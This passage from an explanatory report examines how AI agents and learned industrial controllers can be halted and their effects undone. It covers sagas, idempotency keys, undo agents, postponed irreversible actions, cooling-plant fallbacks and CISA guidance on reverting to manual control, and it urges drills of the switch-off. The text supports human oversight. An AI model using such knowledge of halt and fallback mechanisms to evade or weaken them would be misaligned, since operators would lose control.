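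Within a single database, a transaction prevents this problem by making a group of changes all together or not at all, so an interruption halfway through leaves none of them in place. That doesn't work here because the payment company and the company selling the subscription don't share a database.

Programmers can instead use a saga, which divides a long job into smaller transactions and gives each one a compensating step that undoes its effects (*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). For the renewal, a refund compensates for the charge. If the job fails later, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order. The result isn't quite the same as if nothing had happened, since the customer may have been overdrawn for a day.

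Crash-only software goes further by having no separate shutdown routine. The only way to stop it is to cut it off, and every time it starts, it first recovers from the last interruption. To be able to recover, the program has to record each action before taking it. For the renewal, it would create and save a unique key, called an idempotency key, then send it to the payment company with the request. If the company supports these keys, it treats a second request with the same key as a repeat and doesn't charge again.

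| When the halt comes | What it leaves | What the recovery program does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the charge | a saved key but no payment | confirms that there was no payment, then cancels |
| After the charge, before the reply | a payment that the agent hasn't recorded | finds the payment by its key, then extends the subscription or refunds the money |
| After extending the subscription | a completed renewal but no receipt | sends the receipt |
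| After emailing the receipt | a finished job | nothing |

This recovery program must not depend on the AI, because halting the AI would then halt the repairs too. Some recent work on AI agents has this weakness. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents and saves the inputs, outputs and context of each step, so that compensation can work even if the original agent is no longer available. *RAC* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating steps and their inputs, which the model may get wrong. Another system, STRATUS, has an "undo agent" that keeps a list of the actions taken and reverses them, according to *POLAR* (2026). If the undo agent runs on the same model as the other agents, halting that model would also halt the undo agent.

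Some actions can't be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether they can be compensated for, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that can't. It also notes that if several agents' actions are interleaved, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that postpones irreversible actions. For example, an agent booking a holiday can reserve the flight, hotel and car immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. But the software holds back the confirmation email until the rest of the job has succeeded, so if the agent is halted before then, nobody receives a false confirmation.

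In one test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails it should have blocked and sent all 500 it should have sent. In another, on a customer-service benchmark where each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Most of the alternatives completed at most two, but one that replays work from saved checkpoints completed 16. Atomix depends on every action passing through it and on somebody having labelled each kind of action correctly. It is still a prototype that runs as a single process on one computer.

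Sah and colleagues tested how well agents recover when the reply to a completed action goes missing. Two small open-weight models completed 84 per cent of their tasks when nothing went wrong. With the fault, they completed only 47 per cent of the tasks they had completed without it. Agents that simply retried duplicated an action in 53 per cent of trials. Giving agents a private log of their own actions barely helped, because they couldn't tell from it whether the other company had carried out the request.

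Idempotency keys worked very well where the other company's server supported them, raising the success rate in the subscription task from 40 to 100 per cent. But only three of the 12 test tasks had such servers, and the average benefit across all 12 was too uncertain to establish. Companies that may not know an agent exists therefore partly determine whether it can be interrupted safely.

Sagas have long been used in ordinary business software, and commercial tools such as AWS Step Functions support them. For AI agents, the evidence comes mostly from benchmarks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. None of them measured how well people could undo an agent's outside effects after its authority had lapsed, as happens when an agent is halted.

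### Fallbacks in service

Some of the best-documented fallbacks for a learned controller are in cooling systems. On August 17, 2018, Google announced that an AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the AI sends new actions, which the local control system checks before carrying out. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the local system then goes back to its conventional rules.

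The 2021 trials with Trane used a similar fallback at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Conventional rules ran each cooling plant by default, and the AI gained control only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or couldn't find a permitted action. Staff could also disable the AI if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and someone at Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could regain control.

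*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these trials as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, which seems fair. Neither Google account reports how often the fallback took over or how the plants behaved when it did. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes another building-cooling system in use, which learns on site and operates the valves within built-in safety limits.

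Learned controllers have also been used in harsher settings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mentions one on four gas turbines, and the crew at Yokkaichi can still take over the column. But most operating experience with these controllers comes from buildings, which warm up slowly when the cooling is wrong. A fallback that works in a building might be much too slow for the reactor at 7 °C.

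### Practising the switch-off

The trials with Trane also incidentally used the fallback many times. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and the conventional rules for about three months at each site to compare them in similar weather, so the rules must have taken over dozens of times.

Regular practice of this kind can use little extra energy. The AI saved 9 per cent of the energy at one site and 13 per cent at the other. If the second site went back to the rules for one day a month, it would lose about a thirtieth of the saving, or 0.4 per cent of its cooling energy, and its managers would know that the rules still worked. Where the fallback is a human crew, as at Yokkaichi, the monthly day would also keep the crew in practice.

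On December 3, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so it applies to the waterworks rather than to the company that supplies its AI. The agencies recommend that operators:

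- make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control
- set thresholds for going back to systems without AI, for instance when its outputs fall below a safety standard
- include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety procedures and incident plans
- negotiate with suppliers over when AI features can be disabled, and keep control of that decision
- ask suppliers whether a product can work without a constant connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud

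The last of these would matter a lot if a government ordered the supplier to stop its model. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, which would rule them out as the decision module in a Simplex design.

This advice is sound and covers the customer's side of a halt much better than the AI Kill Switch Act does, but it is voluntary. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and they recommend training and clear procedures. They don't explicitly tell operators to practise switching the AI off. An operator could therefore follow the guidance, write a good plan for manual control, and discover in an emergency that the plan takes too long to carry out.

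For the reactor, a crew could practice on a simulator first, then halt the real optimizer at 2 °C above the design temperature, and later repeat the drill closer to the permitted limit. They should time every takeover. If one takes seven minutes instead of the five the engineers assumed, the highest safe temperature drops from 6.1 °C to 5.0 °C above the design value, and the optimizer's limits have to be lowered to match.
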